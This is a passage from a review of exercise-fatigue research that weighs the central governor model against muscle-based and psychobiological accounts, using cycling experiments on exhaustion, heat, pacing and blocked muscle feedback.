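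In Marcora's account, muscle fatigue matters because tired muscles need a stronger command to produce the same power, so the exercise feels harder and people stop sooner. In experiments that Staiano describes, cyclists whose leg muscles were already tired rated their exertion higher and stopped earlier, though they still had considerable strength in reserve.

Other experiments changed people's motivation or mental state instead. Cabanac offered people different sums of money to hold a muscle contraction and found that they held it longer when the payment was higher (a correlation of 0.989). Marcora and colleagues found that mental tiredness made cycling feel harder and reduced performance without changing heart rate, oxygen use or blood lactate. Muscle failure alone can't easily explain either result. Noakes can accommodate both, because he thinks the brain uses motivation and mental tiredness,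 among other things, to set the pace.

### A sprint after exhaustion

In 2010 Marcora and Staiano tested whether people at exhaustion really can't produce the power they need. Their subjects, ten men from Bangor University's rugby league team, first did a test with rising load, reaching an average peak of 302 watts. They also practiced an all-out sprint of about five seconds.

On a later day they sprinted while fresh, averaging 1,075 watts. After half an hour's rest they rode at 80% of their peak, or 242 watts, for as long as they could, with prizes of £50, £30 and £10 for the longest rides. A ride ended when the man's pedaling stayed below 40 revolutions a minute for more than five seconds despite loud encouragement. The rides lasted an average of 10.5 minutes, and perceived exertion reached 19.6 out of 20. The men then sprinted again immediately and produced 731 watts, three times the power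 at which they had just given up.

The men's sprint power had fallen by 32%, so their muscles had clearly tired, but all ten still exceeded the required 242 watts. Marcora and Staiano concluded that the men had stopped because of the effort, and could sprint because they knew the sprint would last only five seconds.

One objection is that the muscles had time to recover. After giving up, the men rested for about a second, then pedaled for two or three seconds without resistance before the measured part of the sprint. Staiano replies that sprint power recovers with a half-time of about 32 seconds after hard exercise. If a man could produce only 242 watts at exhaustion and recovered toward 1,075 watts with that half-time, he would have regained about 69 watts after four seconds and reached 311, far short of the 731 watts measured. This calculation assumes a single half-time throughout, so a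 very fast early phase of recovery could account for some of the difference.

A more difficult problem is that the men pedaled at about 137 revolutions a minute in the sprints but only about 40 when they gave up. Power equals torque (the turning force on the pedals) multiplied by pedaling speed. The ergometer kept power constant during the ride, so the torque rose as the men slowed down. Producing 242 watts at 40 revolutions a minute takes about 58 newton-meters of torque, while producing 731 watts at 137 revolutions a minute takes only about 51. The sprint therefore didn't show that the men could push as hard as the ride required when they stopped. They probably could have, because muscles can exert more force when they contract slowly, but the experiment didn't measure this. In a response to the experiment, *What limits exercise during high-intensity aerobic exercise?*, Allen and Westerblad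 (2010) described the cause of failure as still unresolved.

Bosio, de Morree and colleagues, including Marcora, dealt with both objections in *Is exercise tolerance limited by muscle fatigue in humans?* (2012) by having eleven people ride to exhaustion and then sprint immediately, both at 60 revolutions a minute. Their peak torque had fallen by 34% but was still twice what the ride required. Electrical activity in a thigh muscle was 49% lower at the end of the ride than in the sprint that followed, so the nervous system could still drive the muscle much harder. *The cardinal exercise stopper* reports a test of the same design, in which average power was 469 watts in the final sprint and the ride had required 269 watts.

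These repeats make it unlikely that the cyclists stopped because their muscles couldn't produce the required power even briefly. It is less certain how much longer they could have ridden. Five seconds at 731 watts takes as much work as about 15 seconds at 242 watts. Staiano argues that the men could have continued for much longer than five seconds, because people can always sustain a lower power for longer. But a sprint draws on fuels and muscle fibers that may not sustain several more minutes of riding.

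The finding also may not hold for all athletes or tests. Physiologists at the University of Leeds reported in 2016 that endurance-trained men had no such reserve at the end of a test with steadily rising load, and Marcora and several colleagues disputed this in a letter. Even if the finding holds generally, it doesn't favor Marcora's account over that of Noakes, who also expects people to stop with capacity left and use it when the end is near.

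Staiano's thesis also looked at whether pain, rather than effort, makes people stop. Twelve endurance athletes held a hand in ice water to set the upper end of their pain scale and then cycled to exhaustion. Perceived exertion rose until they stopped, but muscle pain reached only a moderate level.

### Whether evidence could refute the governor

Shephard listed what should be true if the governor existed and looked for evidence of each prediction. Evolution should have favored it, it should protect the organs, neither the heart's output nor oxygen uptake should reach a ceiling, and the brain should hold muscle activity below its maximum during peak effort. He found no convincing support for any of these predictions.

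The evolutionary argument is weak on both sides. A hunter that avoids collapse can hunt again, but an animal that holds back while a predator chases it may die. Shephard adds that human hunters in traditional societies have depended more on skill and knowledge than on tolerating fatigue.

On whether a governor protects athletes, Shephard cites 19 cases of acute kidney failure among runners in South Africa's Comrades Marathon between 1969 and 1986, and 21 deaths from heat stroke among American football players between 1995 and 2001. About half of ultramarathon runners have raised blood levels of myoglobin, a protein that leaks from damaged muscle. Shephard accepts that few people die relative to the number at risk. The cases rule out a governor that always prevents such harm, but not one that usually does.

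Shephard's objection to the evidence from muscle activity is stronger. In a 100 km cycling trial, average power in the hard 4 km stretches fell from 318 watts in the first to 278 in the last, while electrical activity in a thigh muscle fell from 16% to 11% of its level in a maximal contraction. The researchers took this as a sign of protective restraint. But electrical activity fell by almost a third while power fell by only an eighth, so one is a poor guide to the other. Shephard points out that changes in temperature or electrode position could have affected the signal. The researchers also didn't measure a maximal contraction at the end, which would have helped show how much of the drop came from restraint.

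Marcora and the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little*, call the model "controversial at best and unfalsifiable at worst". They also say that everyday situations disconfirm it. These two charges can both be true only if they apply to different versions of the model. The strict claim about safety is testable, and injured athletes count against it. The looser claim, that the brain adjusts effort to everything that matters, fits almost any result. Noakes and Marino took the arm-and-leg data as proof of a governor, while the experimenters took the same data as evidence against one, which shows how hard it is to agree on a test.

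Marcora also argues that the governor is redundant. If the brain's unconscious limit on muscle use works, people have little need to feel fatigue. If people slow down because they feel fatigued, a conscious decision is enough and the unconscious limit is unnecessary. This argument is not decisive, because bodies often have more than one safeguard against the same danger. But it does mean that people slowing down when they feel tired is not evidence for an additional, unconscious safeguard.

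Noakes's main reply is that his critics rely on laboratory tests that don't allow pacing, and so make failure look like the natural end of exercise. Marino made a similar point in his review of Hopkins's article, saying that opponents treat the governor only as an explanation of maximal exercise, although it is meant to cover many other conditions. He conceded that evidence for the governor was scarce compared with that for the classical view, but expected more to come.

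The reply about pacing is a fair objection to a theory of muscle failure, which has trouble explaining the end spurt, but it is weaker against Marcora, who explains pacing by conscious choice. Hopkins also objects to the wider claim. He argues that physiologists have known for generations that the brain controls everyday exercise, and that calling this control a governor lends undeserved support to the idea of a special mechanism that limits maximal performance.

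### Where the accounts differ

All sides accept that muscles weaken during exercise, that signals from the body reach the brain, and that motivation affects performance. Shephard, for instance, agrees that higher parts of the brain use experience and coaching to help set the pace of a one-mile race. The sides disagree about what the brain does with this information and why.

| Account | Is the regulation subconscious? | Does it protect against catastrophe? | Does it need a dedicated controller? |
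|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral limitation | Yes, where muscle chemistry or blood flow sets the limit | Only as a side effect of losing power | No |
| Task dependency | Depends on the task | Fatigue in the muscle may do so | No |
| Psychobiological model | No, people decide how much effort to make | Only if the effort becomes too great before harm occurs | No |
| Central governor | Mostly, with conscious feelings of fatigue | Yes, that is its purpose | Yes in early versions, a network in later ones |

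The idea of a dedicated controller has lost the most support. *Task Failure in Endurance Sports*, a 2026 review, describes the central governor as historically influential but increasingly criticized for lacking evidence and for relying on an outdated idea of a single governor. Neuroscientists now favor explanations based on processes spread across the brain, in which different structures can do the same job. The review also warns against inferring what someone is thinking or feeling from activity in a particular brain area.

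*Fatigue in Chronic Respiratory Diseases* (2018) describes the work of Enoka and Duchateau, who divide fatigue into *performance fatigability*, the declining ability of nerves and muscles to do a task, and *perceived fatigability*, the sensations that come with it. They argue that the two interact. A cyclist who stops with power to spare has both, since the muscles have weakened and the effort has become hard to bear.

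The central governor theory still has supporters. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (2026) calls it a leading framework for how the body regulates fatigue. *Autonomic dysfunction and exercise intolerance in post-COVID-19* (2023) reports growing evidence against it, but adds that researchers still disagree about how far fatigue is under voluntary control.

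## Do athletes slow down before they are in danger?

Both sides of the governor dispute agree that athletes slow down in hot weather, but they disagree about when the slowing starts and what triggers it. A reactive limit would cut power once the body was close to overheating. If power falls while core temperature is still safe, the cause must act earlier. It could be a forecast of overheating or a simple reaction to a signal that comes before the danger.

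### Forecasts and early warning signals

A *forecast* combines the body's present state with information about what lies ahead, such as the distance left to ride. An *early warning signal* is something the athlete can sense now that usually comes before harm, such as hot skin. Mündel, Raman and Schlader (2016) point out that the skin responds more readily than the core to a change in the surroundings, so a person who acts on skin temperature can escape the heat before it reaches the deep organs.

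Suppose a cyclist has hot skin and a core temperature of 38.4°C that is rising by 0.05°C a minute. At that rate, the cyclist would finish at a safe 38.9°C with ten minutes left, but at 40.4°C with forty minutes left. A cyclist who forecasts the final temperature would slow down only in the second case, while one who reacts only to hot skin would slow down equally in both. Anyone who watched only the second case couldn't tell which rule the cyclist was following. To find out, researchers have to hold the body's signals constant and change what the athlete expects.

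Even then, reacting and forecasting are hard to separate. Heylighen and Joslyn's thermostat with an outdoor sensor is a feedforward device, but it only reacts to the temperature outside. Evolution or years of training may likewise have built a forecast into the reaction to hot skin, because hot skin has usually led to a hot core. In ordinary conditions, this reaction would protect the core about as well as a calculation would. It would do worse in unusual ones, for instance by slowing a rider two minutes from the finish.

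### Cycling at 35°C and at 15°C

The best-known heat experiment comes from Noakes's laboratory in Cape Town. In *Impaired exercise performance in the heat is associated with an anticipatory reduction* (Tucker, Rauch and colleagues, 2004), ten male cyclists rode a 20 km time trial at 35°C and another at 15°C. They chose their own pace and received no feedback except the distance covered. They took 29.6 minutes in the heat and 28.8 minutes in the cool. They averaged 255 watts in the heat, 6% less than the 272 watts they averaged in the cool.

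Power was the same in both rides for the first 30% of the ride time. It then drifted down in the heat until the 80% mark but stayed level in the cool. At 10 km, core temperature averaged 38.4°C in the heat and 38.3°C in the cool. It differed significantly only at the finish, where it was 39.2°C in the heat and 38.8°C in the cool. Both values are well below the 41°C that Tucker and colleagues associate with heatstroke.

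A hot core can't have been the direct cause of the slowing. The cyclists had already begun to slow 10 km into the hot ride, yet they sprinted at the end of the cool ride with a higher core temperature. In both rides they produced their highest power in the last 5%, when they were hottest. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the brain anticipates an abnormal rise in temperature and recruits less muscle to prevent it.

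The timing is less clear than this conclusion suggests. Power in the heat was not significantly lower than in the cool until 80% of the ride, or roughly 16 km. Core temperature did not differ significantly at 15 km but did at 20 km, the next measurement. The two differences therefore became detectable within a few kilometers of each other, and the claim that power fell first depends mainly on the gradual decline in power during the hot ride. Core temperature also rose about a fifth faster in the heat, by 0.085°C per kilometer compared with 0.070°C in the cool. That difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with ten riders could easily miss a real one.

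The muscle recordings are also limited. Equipment trouble left usable data from only eight riders, and each reading covered five seconds of activity in one thigh muscle. Activity was lower in the heat at 10 km and 20 km, but the difference at 15 km was not significant. During the hot ride, activity stayed level both while power declined and when the riders sprinted at the end. The recordings provide some evidence that the cyclists used less muscle in the heat, but little evidence of when the reduction began.

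Two other explanations fit these results without requiring a forecast. In the heat, the riders' skin was hotter at all four places measured throughout the ride, so they had a warning signal from the start. Because both rides were 20 km long, the experiment couldn't show whether skin that hot would have affected riders less on a shorter ride.

The other explanation is that heat simply lowers what an athlete can do. Marino (2026), in *Perspective*, accepts that the heart pumps less blood and peak oxygen uptake drops as heat builds up during a long ride. A cyclist who works at 68% of a 400-watt maximum produces 272 watts. If the maximum drops to 375 watts, the same relative effort produces 255 watts. The riders' heart rates and exertion ratings were similar in the two trials, as expected if they had kept to the same relative effort. Tucker and colleagues argued instead that a lower power ought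 to feel easier, and proposed that the brain keeps the feeling of effort high so that the athlete won't speed up again.

Later experiments confirmed that people slow down at safe core temperatures. In *Aerobic performance is degraded, despite modest hyperthermia, in hot environments* (2010), Ely and colleagues had eight men cycle for half an hour at a moderate pace and then do as much work as possible in 15 minutes. The men did less work in 40°C air than in 21°C air, although their core temperature was only modestly raised.

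In *Neuromuscular Activity during Cycling Performance in Hot/Dry and Hot/Humid Conditions*, Baillot, Hue and colleagues (2021) repeated the 20 km design with ten athletes from Guadeloupe who were used to the heat. The athletes averaged 44.6 minutes in humid heat, 43.9 in dry heat and 40.7 in mild conditions. From 11 km onward, their thigh muscle activity was lower in humid heat than in mild conditions, although core temperature had not differed over the first 10 km. They finished the humid ride with a core temperature of 39.2°C and no sign of heat illness.

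This fits an anticipatory limit better, because muscle activity did fall as the ride went on. But the athletes also had higher heart rates in the humid heat and rated the ride as harder, so they had warning signs. Dry heat slowed them nearly as much as humid heat, yet muscle activity declined significantly over the whole ride only in the humid trial. The drop in muscle activity therefore can't explain most of the lost speed.

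Strain that builds up during a ride can't explain a slower start. Marino and colleagues had earlier compared smaller African runners with heavier Caucasian runners over 8 km. At 35°C the smaller runners were faster from the start, when core temperature was about 38°C in both groups. At 15°C the groups performed alike. Heavier runners tend to store more heat at a given speed, so they had more reason to start cautiously. In 2026, however, Marino conceded that differences in body size and relative heat production may explain part of the result. He now describes this and the other early heat studies as "compatible with, rather than definitive proof of" anticipation.

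### Exhaustion at 40°C

Before these experiments, the leading explanation was the Danish physiologist Bodil Nielsen's 1993 proposal that people stop exercising when they reach a critical core temperature. As Physiology News describes the idea, fatigue at that temperature protects the body from thermal injury, and Nielsen suggested that heat might cause this fatigue by reducing motivation.

Nybo and Nielsen (2001), in *Hyperthermia and central fatigue during prolonged exercise in humans*, tested how overheating affects the brain's drive to the muscles. Fourteen men cycled at 60% of their maximal oxygen uptake. In 40°C air, they were exhausted after an average of 50 minutes, with a core temperature of 40.0°C. In 18°C air, their core temperature settled at about 38.0°C, and they cycled for an hour without becoming exhausted.

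Immediately after cycling, the men straightened the knee as hard as they could for two minutes while the researchers stimulated the nerve to the thigh muscles. If stimulation adds force, the brain was not driving the muscle fully. The men's own effort supplied 54% of the total force after the hot ride and 82% after the cool one. The total force was about the same after both rides, so the heat had not weakened the muscle itself. Handgrip force declined in the same way, although the men had not been exercising their hands.

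These results show that a very hot person can't sustain a full voluntary effort. The men could still drive the muscle hard at first, since their force during the first five seconds of the contraction was as high after the hot ride as after the cool one. The experiment doesn't establish a threshold at 40°C, because it compared only two core temperatures, and drive might decline gradually between them.

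The findings don't contradict those of Tucker and colleagues. Nybo and Nielsen fixed the workload, so their subjects couldn't slow down, whereas people who set their own pace may ease off early and never reach 40°C. A loss of drive at 40°C would then be a second, reactive limit. It could be protective, since it would act below the temperature of heatstroke, or it could be an effect of heat on the brain that serves no protective purpose.

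Neither limit is dependable. In 2025 Nybo described an athlete who was not used to the heat and started a desert time trial too fast. The athlete's pace collapsed, and core temperature rose above 41°C. Marino replies that a single case can't settle how the body works, and that a control system with delayed feedback could behave this way. But anticipation is supposed to overcome delayed feedback.

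### Heat storage or hot skin

If the brain slows people down while their core temperature is still safe, it must be using other information. Tucker and colleagues suggested that it tracks the rate of *heat storage*, meaning how fast the body gains heat. In 2006, Tucker and a partly different group of colleagues had cyclists ride at 15, 25 and 35°C, changing their power as much as they liked to keep their perceived exertion at 16 on Borg's scale.

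Power fell fastest at 35°C. The group calculated that the body also stored heat faster at 35°C during the first few minutes, after which the rates evened out. The brain seemed to have detected the rapid gain and reduced power in time to bring heat storage back to normal, apparently forecasting from an early measurement.

The calculation was the weak point. Ravanelli, Cramer and colleagues (2014), in *Do greater rates of body heat storage precede the accelerated reduction*, repeated the test with eight volunteers at 19, 25 and 34°C and reproduced the slowing. Power fell to 70% of its starting level after 40.7 minutes at 34°C and after 53.5 minutes at 19°C. But before the slowing, they found no difference between conditions in how fast temperature rose in the esophagus, another measure of core temperature.

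Ravanelli and colleagues also showed how the apparent difference could have arisen. The usual formula estimates heat storage from rectal and skin temperature, so a brief change in skin temperature can appear as a loss of heat from the whole body. This happened when they applied it to the first five minutes at 19°C. The formula gave a loss of 32 kilojoules a minute, which would have required evaporating sweat to remove about 56 kilojoules a minute. But on average the volunteers didn't begin to sweat on the thigh until almost five minutes into the ride, or on the back until more than seven. A fuller account of the heat the volunteers produced and lost gave a gain of 21 kilojoules a minute.

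Eight volunteers are too few to rule out a small difference in core temperature, but the error in the formula removes the main evidence that the brain monitors heat storage. The evidence still shows that people slow down faster when their skin is hotter.

Skin temperature is a simpler candidate, and it predicts behavior fairly well. Mündel and colleagues report that it can change how people exercise in the heat without any difference in core temperature. *An advanced empirical model for quantifying the impact of heat and climate*, a study of physical work rather than sport, estimates how much work people can do at a fixed heart rate. That amount fell as skin temperature rose, while core temperature was not a useful predictor. Workers who can set their own pace rarely reach a core temperature of 39°C. However, hot skin and hot surroundings go together, so a correlation can't show that the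 brain is responding to the skin.

Experiments that changed skin temperature directly have given mixed results. Thomas, Cullen and colleagues (2019), in *Independent or simultaneous lowering of core and skin temperature has no impact*, cooled ten men before 46 minutes of self-paced running at about 34°C, using an ice drink for the core, a garment for the skin, or both. None of the three methods changed the men's performance, though the cooling may have worn off as they ran.

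The length of the task may matter. *Effects of visual thermal cues on thermal perception and thermoregulation while cycling* contrasts the 2006 trials, which lasted 34 to 50 minutes, with a 7.5 km time trial that took about 12 minutes. In the shorter trial, cyclists with hotter skin didn't report greater exertion. Hot skin may take time to have an effect, or the brain may give it less weight when the finish is near, which would be a real forecast. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same people ride in the same heat on two days, telling them to expect a 12-minute ride on one day and a 45-minute ride on the other, and comparing their first ten minutes.

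### Sprinting with five or thirty sprints to come

Researchers have already varied what people expect in trials outside the heat. *Performance Kinetics During Repeated Sprints is Influenced by Knowledge of Task Endpoint* describes an experiment in which twelve men who played team sports cycled in sets of five sprints, each lasting five seconds. On different days they did one, two, four or six sets, and they knew the number beforehand. The researchers told them to go as hard as they could in every sprint and shouted encouragement.

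The men did 7.8% less work in the first sprint when they expected thirty sprints than when they expected five, and 5.1% less over the first five sprints. Electrical activity in their thigh muscles was also lower. They had done only the same warm-up before the first sprint, so fatigue signals from their muscles could not explain why they held back in it. Only the number of sprints they expected was different. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that people reduce effort because of what they expect to come.

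The size of the effect is less certain. The study tested twelve men and made many comparisons, so some statistically significant differences could have arisen by chance. The men also did about the same work in the first set whether they expected five sprints or ten, whereas an earlier experiment by Billaut and colleagues had found a difference. The later paper, which Billaut co-wrote, suggests that its two-minute rests between sets may have made ten sprints seem less daunting.

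It is also unclear what the men were predicting. The force their thigh muscles produced in response to nerve stimulation fell by between 33% and 42%, with no significant difference between five sprints and thirty. According to the paper, this suggests that people pace themselves to avoid excessive muscle fatigue and the unpleasant sensations that come with it. Such fatigue is not an injury, and thirty short sprints pose little danger to a trained man. Expecting discomfort, as in Marcora's model, would explain the slower first sprint just as well as expecting harm.

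The restraint may be partly voluntary. Hureau and colleagues found no pacing in a similar test when they told people not to pace themselves, paid them, and let them reject any sprint they felt was not maximal. An unconscious safety mechanism should not disappear so easily, but their test had at most ten sprints, which gave people less reason to hold back.

Other experiments show that people can quickly correct their pace once they have started. In *Effect of different pacing strategies on 4-km cycling time trial performance* (Vieira-Cavalcante, Venancio-Dallan and colleagues, 2023), twelve cyclists rode 4 km at their own pace. In another trial, they had to sprint for ten seconds and then hold 5% more than their usual average power for the rest of the first kilometer. As soon as they could choose their own power again, they cut it below the level of their self-paced ride. Their final sprint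 was also weaker, but they finished in almost the same time, 380.2 seconds against 379.8 at their own pace.

That looks like quick feedback from tired muscles, but the cyclists may instead have worked out that they had used too much energy too early. Their heart rates and exertion ratings at 1 km were no higher than in the self-paced trial, and they knew they had 3 km to go. Because the distance was always the same, Vieira-Cavalcante and colleagues could not tell whether the cyclists were reacting to fatigue or recalculating their pace.

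The body also anticipates exercise in ways that don't restrain effort. In *Physiological role of anticipatory cardiorespiratory responses to exercise*, people lasted 14.6% longer on average in a hard ride when they could anticipate its start than when they could not. Anticipation prepared the heart and lungs for work and improved performance. Evidence of feedforward control during exercise is therefore not enough to establish that a governor exists.

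### False temperature readings

If people slow down in the heat because they expect to overheat, a false temperature reading should change their pace. Castle and colleagues gave cyclists false readings of the room's temperature and their own body temperature during a 30-minute self-paced ride at 33°C. The cyclists rated their early exertion lower and did more work, which offset the usual loss of performance in the heat. Hanson and colleagues falsified only the room temperature during a 5 km run at 31°C and found no significant effect, though exertion ratings after the first kilometer tended to be about 0.6 points lower.

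In *The impact of environmental temperature deception on perceived exertion during fixed-intensity exercise*, Borg, Stewart and colleagues review both trials before describing their own. (This is not the Borg who devised the exertion scale.) They had eleven trained cyclists ride for 30 minutes at half their peak power, once at 24°C and three times at 33°C. On the hot days they told the cyclists that the room was at 28, 33 or 38°C, and put up a sign with that figure. Afterward, all eleven said they had not noticed the deception.

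The cyclists' exertion ratings averaged 13.0 when they thought it was 28°C, 13.0 when they knew the true temperature and 13.1 when they thought it was 38°C. In the last case their hearts beat about three beats a minute faster, but they didn't find the ride harder. Real heat did raise the ratings. This suggests that the feeling of effort depends more on the body's signals than on beliefs about the temperature.

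Borg and colleagues fixed the workload so that changes in power could not hide changes in exertion, but this meant the cyclists could not choose their pace. Believing that a room is at 38°C might make people start more slowly, even if a given power feels the same to them. The cyclists also had little to fear from a moderate half-hour ride. The result is evidence against beliefs about heat directly changing perceived exertion, but it doesn't show whether they change the starting pace. Castle and colleagues' positive result remains the main evidence that they do, and it needs repeating with each kind of false reading on its own.

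In *The effect of a covert manipulation of ambient temperature on heat storage* (2012), people cycled for an hour at a constant perceived exertion. Without telling them, the researchers raised the room temperature from 20 to 35°C after 20 minutes and lowered it again after 40. Average power was 135 watts in the first 20 minutes, 133 in the hot period and 120 in the last 20 minutes.

The riders' power barely changed in the hot period and fell once the room was cool again. If they had been reacting quickly to hot skin, their power should have dropped in the heat and recovered afterward. Changes in power from moment to moment also didn't follow skin temperature, core temperature, heat storage or sweating. All the riders went through the temperatures in the same order, so the late fall could be a delayed effect of the heat or ordinary tiredness. Still, the result counts against the view that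 people slow down in the heat merely by reacting to their skin. It fits the idea that they pace themselves partly on knowledge of the conditions, which these riders lacked.

### Ion channels as heat sensors

The latest proposal, from Marino's 2026 article, is that *transient receptor potential (TRP) channels* might allow the body to detect heat early enough to adjust effort. These proteins let charged particles through a membrane when the temperature changes or certain chemicals are present. One of them, TRPV1, responds to heat and to capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot. Others respond to cold or to normal brain temperature.

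In Marino's account, as in Noakes's, athletes start at a pace based on experience and knowledge of the finish. As muscle and skin warm up, TRP channels open and help send nerve signals to the brain. The brain combines these with signals about mechanical strain and chemical changes in the muscle, such as rising acidity, and then adjusts sweating, blood flow and effort. Marino thinks this could reconcile the two sides, because the combined strain of heat on the body that critics describe would be the information an anticipatory system uses.

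Researchers have established several parts of this chain separately. Sensory nerves contain TRP channels, and so do some heat-sensitive cells in the hypothalamus, the brain region that regulates temperature. Lotteau and colleagues found working TRPV1 channels in the calcium store of mouse muscle, where heat can make them release calcium. Luo and colleagues found that feeding capsaicin to mice improved endurance in normal mice but not in those bred without TRPV1.

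None of this shows that TRP channels affect pacing. Marino acknowledges that the mouse experiments concern how muscle adapts over weeks of training, not how an animal adjusts its effort from minute to minute. Direct evidence in humans is limited, and he calls the link to pacing a hypothesis. His article proposes a plausible sensor but reports no new experiments on athletes.

Any account in which the body reacts to heat needs a way to detect it, with or without anticipation, so a heat sensor alone is also not evidence that the body anticipates. Marino suggests that TRPV1 may behave like a threshold, with its activity rising sharply once the tissue is hot enough and then leveling off. It would then act more like an alarm than a gauge of how fast heat is building up. In his framework, anticipation comes from the athlete's knowledge of the finish, and ion channels don't explain how the brain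 uses that knowledge.

The framework can accommodate almost any pattern of pacing. Early signals would produce gradual slowing, and late or exaggerated ones would produce a sudden collapse like the one in the desert. Neither outcome is evidence against the framework unless researchers measure the delay and the strength of the response beforehand. Marino proposes tests that could provide such evidence. In one, researchers would warm the thigh muscles by 1 to 2°C during self-paced cycling while holding core and skin temperature constant. If power, muscle activity and the rise in core temperature were unchanged, the prediction would be false. In another, they would warm or cool the skin at a matched core temperature and see whether pace changed.

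Both tests change the signal but not the athlete's expectations. A positive result would show that warm muscle or skin makes people slow down, but this could be a fixed reaction rather than anticipation.

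## What happens when warning signals are blocked or overridden

During a hard ride, muscle acidity, core temperature and perceived exertion rise together, often while power falls. Researchers can't tell from observation alone which of these changes slowed the cyclist, but they can learn more by removing one. If cyclists ride harder once a drug has blocked the nerve signals from their legs, those signals had been restraining them. If they also finish in a worse state than usual, the restraint had been protecting them. Cyclists could ride harder without finishing in a worse state, because a signal could hold effort back for no useful purpose.

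### Fentanyl and the 5 km time trial

Thin nerve fibers called group III and group IV afferents carry signals from the muscles to the spinal cord. Most group III fibers respond to stretch and contraction, while group IV fibers respond mainly to chemicals that build up during exercise. Markus Amann, Jerome Dempsey and their colleagues suspected that this feedback makes the brain reduce its drive to the muscles. They first blocked it with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, during a 5 km cycling time trial. In *When fatiguing cycling muscles complain, the brain insightfully responds!*, Amann and Dempsey report that the brain's drive rose but the cyclists rode more slowly. Lidocaine also weakens the outgoing signals that make muscles contract.

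The group then switched to fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. Injected into the spinal canal in the lower back, it reduces incoming feedback without affecting outgoing signals. In *Opioid-mediated muscle afferents inhibit central motor drive and limit peripheral muscle fatigue* (Amann, Proctor and colleagues, 2009), eight cyclists rode 5 km three times, once without an injection, once after fentanyl and once after a saline placebo injection. The trial was double-blind, and fentanyl did not change the strength of the cyclists' thigh muscles.

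The cyclists started faster on fentanyl than on the placebo. Over the first 2.5 km, electrical activity in the thigh was 12% higher and power was 6% higher. Over the second 2.5 km, power was 11% lower than on the placebo, although electrical activity was about the same. Finishing times were similar.

To measure fatigue in the muscle itself, the researchers stimulated the nerve to the thigh before and after each ride and recorded the force of the twitch. The twitch was 33% weaker after the placebo ride and 46% weaker after the fentanyl ride. Blood lactate was also higher on fentanyl, and arterial blood carried less oxygen. Amann and Dempsey add that the athletes had trouble walking afterward. Blocking the signal raised their output for half the race but left their muscles in a worse state at the end.

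The cyclists still knew how far they had to ride after the injection, yet they misjudged the start. Pacing apparently needs current information from the muscles as well as knowledge of the distance. Tucker's template model would predict the mistake, because in it cyclists speed up when their perceived exertion is below the template. According to the review *Lactic acidosis*, fentanyl lowered perceived exertion early in rides like these but not at the end. This finding also counts against Marcora and Staiano's view that the sense of effort comes mainly from the brain's command to the muscles. That command was at least as strong as usual, so by their account the ride should not have felt easier.

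### The same nerves support breathing and blood flow

Part of the extra fatigue came from a reduced oxygen supply to the muscles, because the blocked group III and IV fibers also help to raise breathing, heart rate and blood pressure during exercise.

This is clearest at a fixed workload, where nobody can start too fast. Amann's group had seven men cycle to exhaustion at 80% of their peak power. They lasted 8.7 minutes with normal feedback and 6.8 minutes on fentanyl. *Implications of group III and IV muscle afferents for high-intensity endurance exercise* reports that on fentanyl the men's blood pressure was 8% lower and their heart rate 10% lower, though these differences shrank toward the end. They also breathed too little for the work they were doing, and their blood oxygen saturation dropped by 3%.

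Amann, Wan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Influence of Group III/IV Muscle Afferent Feedback* that in such rides, the brain's drive to the muscles does not rise significantly above normal until three or four minutes have passed. Greater effort therefore can't explain the early part of the faster fatigue. The feedback seems both to restrain the muscles and to keep them supplied with blood and oxygen, and fentanyl interferes with both functions. Some of the protection the cyclists lost in the 5 km trial was ordinary support from the heart and lungs.

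A poorer oxygen supply could also have canceled any gain from blocking the feedback, which weakens the case that the feedback doesn't limit performance. *Lactic acidosis* argues that the feedback can't be impairing performance, since blocking it did not improve performance. *Task Failure during Exercise to Exhaustion in Normoxia and Hypoxia* likewise concludes that reflexes triggered by chemicals in the muscle do not limit performance. But the faster first half in the 5 km trial suggests that blocking the feedback did produce a gain.

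Fentanyl could also have affected the brain directly. Researchers check for this by having people pedal with their arms after the injection, because any fentanyl that reached the brain should change their breathing. In *The role of group III/IV afferent feedback*, fentanyl produced no detectable difference in breathing or heart rate during arm cycling at 30 watts. Amann and colleagues estimate in their 2020 review that the drug blocks only 55 to 60% of the feedback from these nerves, so their full effect is probably larger than the experiments suggest.

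The size of the restraint is less certain than its existence. Electrical activity during the rides indicates that the brain drives the muscles harder when feedback from them is blocked. Tests after exercise should then show that people are better able to activate their muscles fully. Some studies found this, one found no difference and others found the opposite. The 2020 review attributes the conflict partly to delays before the tests, since people recover quickly.

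### A ceiling on muscle fatigue

Amann and Dempsey proposed that feedback from the muscles keeps peripheral fatigue from passing a *critical threshold*, which differs from person to person. The idea came from experiments that changed the amount of oxygen in cyclists' blood. *Is the End-Exercise Potentiated-Twitch Decrement a Regulated Variable?* (Ramos-Jiménez, Rubio-Valles and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one in which eight trained cyclists averaged 275 watts with the least oxygen and 357 watts with the most. Their thigh muscles were 33 to 35% weaker at the end at every oxygen level. In another experiment, cyclists began a time trial with thigh muscles already 36% weaker than normal. They produced 14% less power than when they started fresh and finished with about the same fatigue.

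The fentanyl trial shows that muscles still have capacity left at the level of fatigue where cyclists usually stop, because the same cyclists went on to a 46% fall in twitch force. In a later experiment, twitch force fell by 52% with the drug and 31% without it, and chemical changes in the muscle were 47% to 129% larger than usual. These results are the best evidence that a signal, rather than the muscle's physical limit, normally limits fatigue.

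The threshold itself is harder to defend. Ramos-Jiménez and colleagues collected cases in which it moved:

| Comparison | Loss of twitch force at the end |
|---|---|
| Cycling 4 km, 20 km and 40 km | 40%, 31% and 29% |
| Trail races under 60 km and over 100 km | 14% and 28% |
| Knee extensions with one leg and with both | 44% and 33% |
| Cycling fresh and after tiring the arms | 38% and 26% |

Longer events produced less muscle fatigue in cyclists but more in runners. Supporters of the threshold accept that it varies with the task, and Hureau, Romer and Amann, in *The ‘sensory tolerance limit’*, defend it only within a given task and set of conditions.

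They also respond to the arm experiment, in which people who had tired their arms lasted 4.3 minutes on the bicycle instead of 7.5. They argue that stopping below a threshold does not disprove it, and that only an experiment in which people voluntarily went past it would. This is correct if the threshold is a ceiling. But people who stopped well below it must have stopped for some other reason, so the threshold explains less than it first seemed to.

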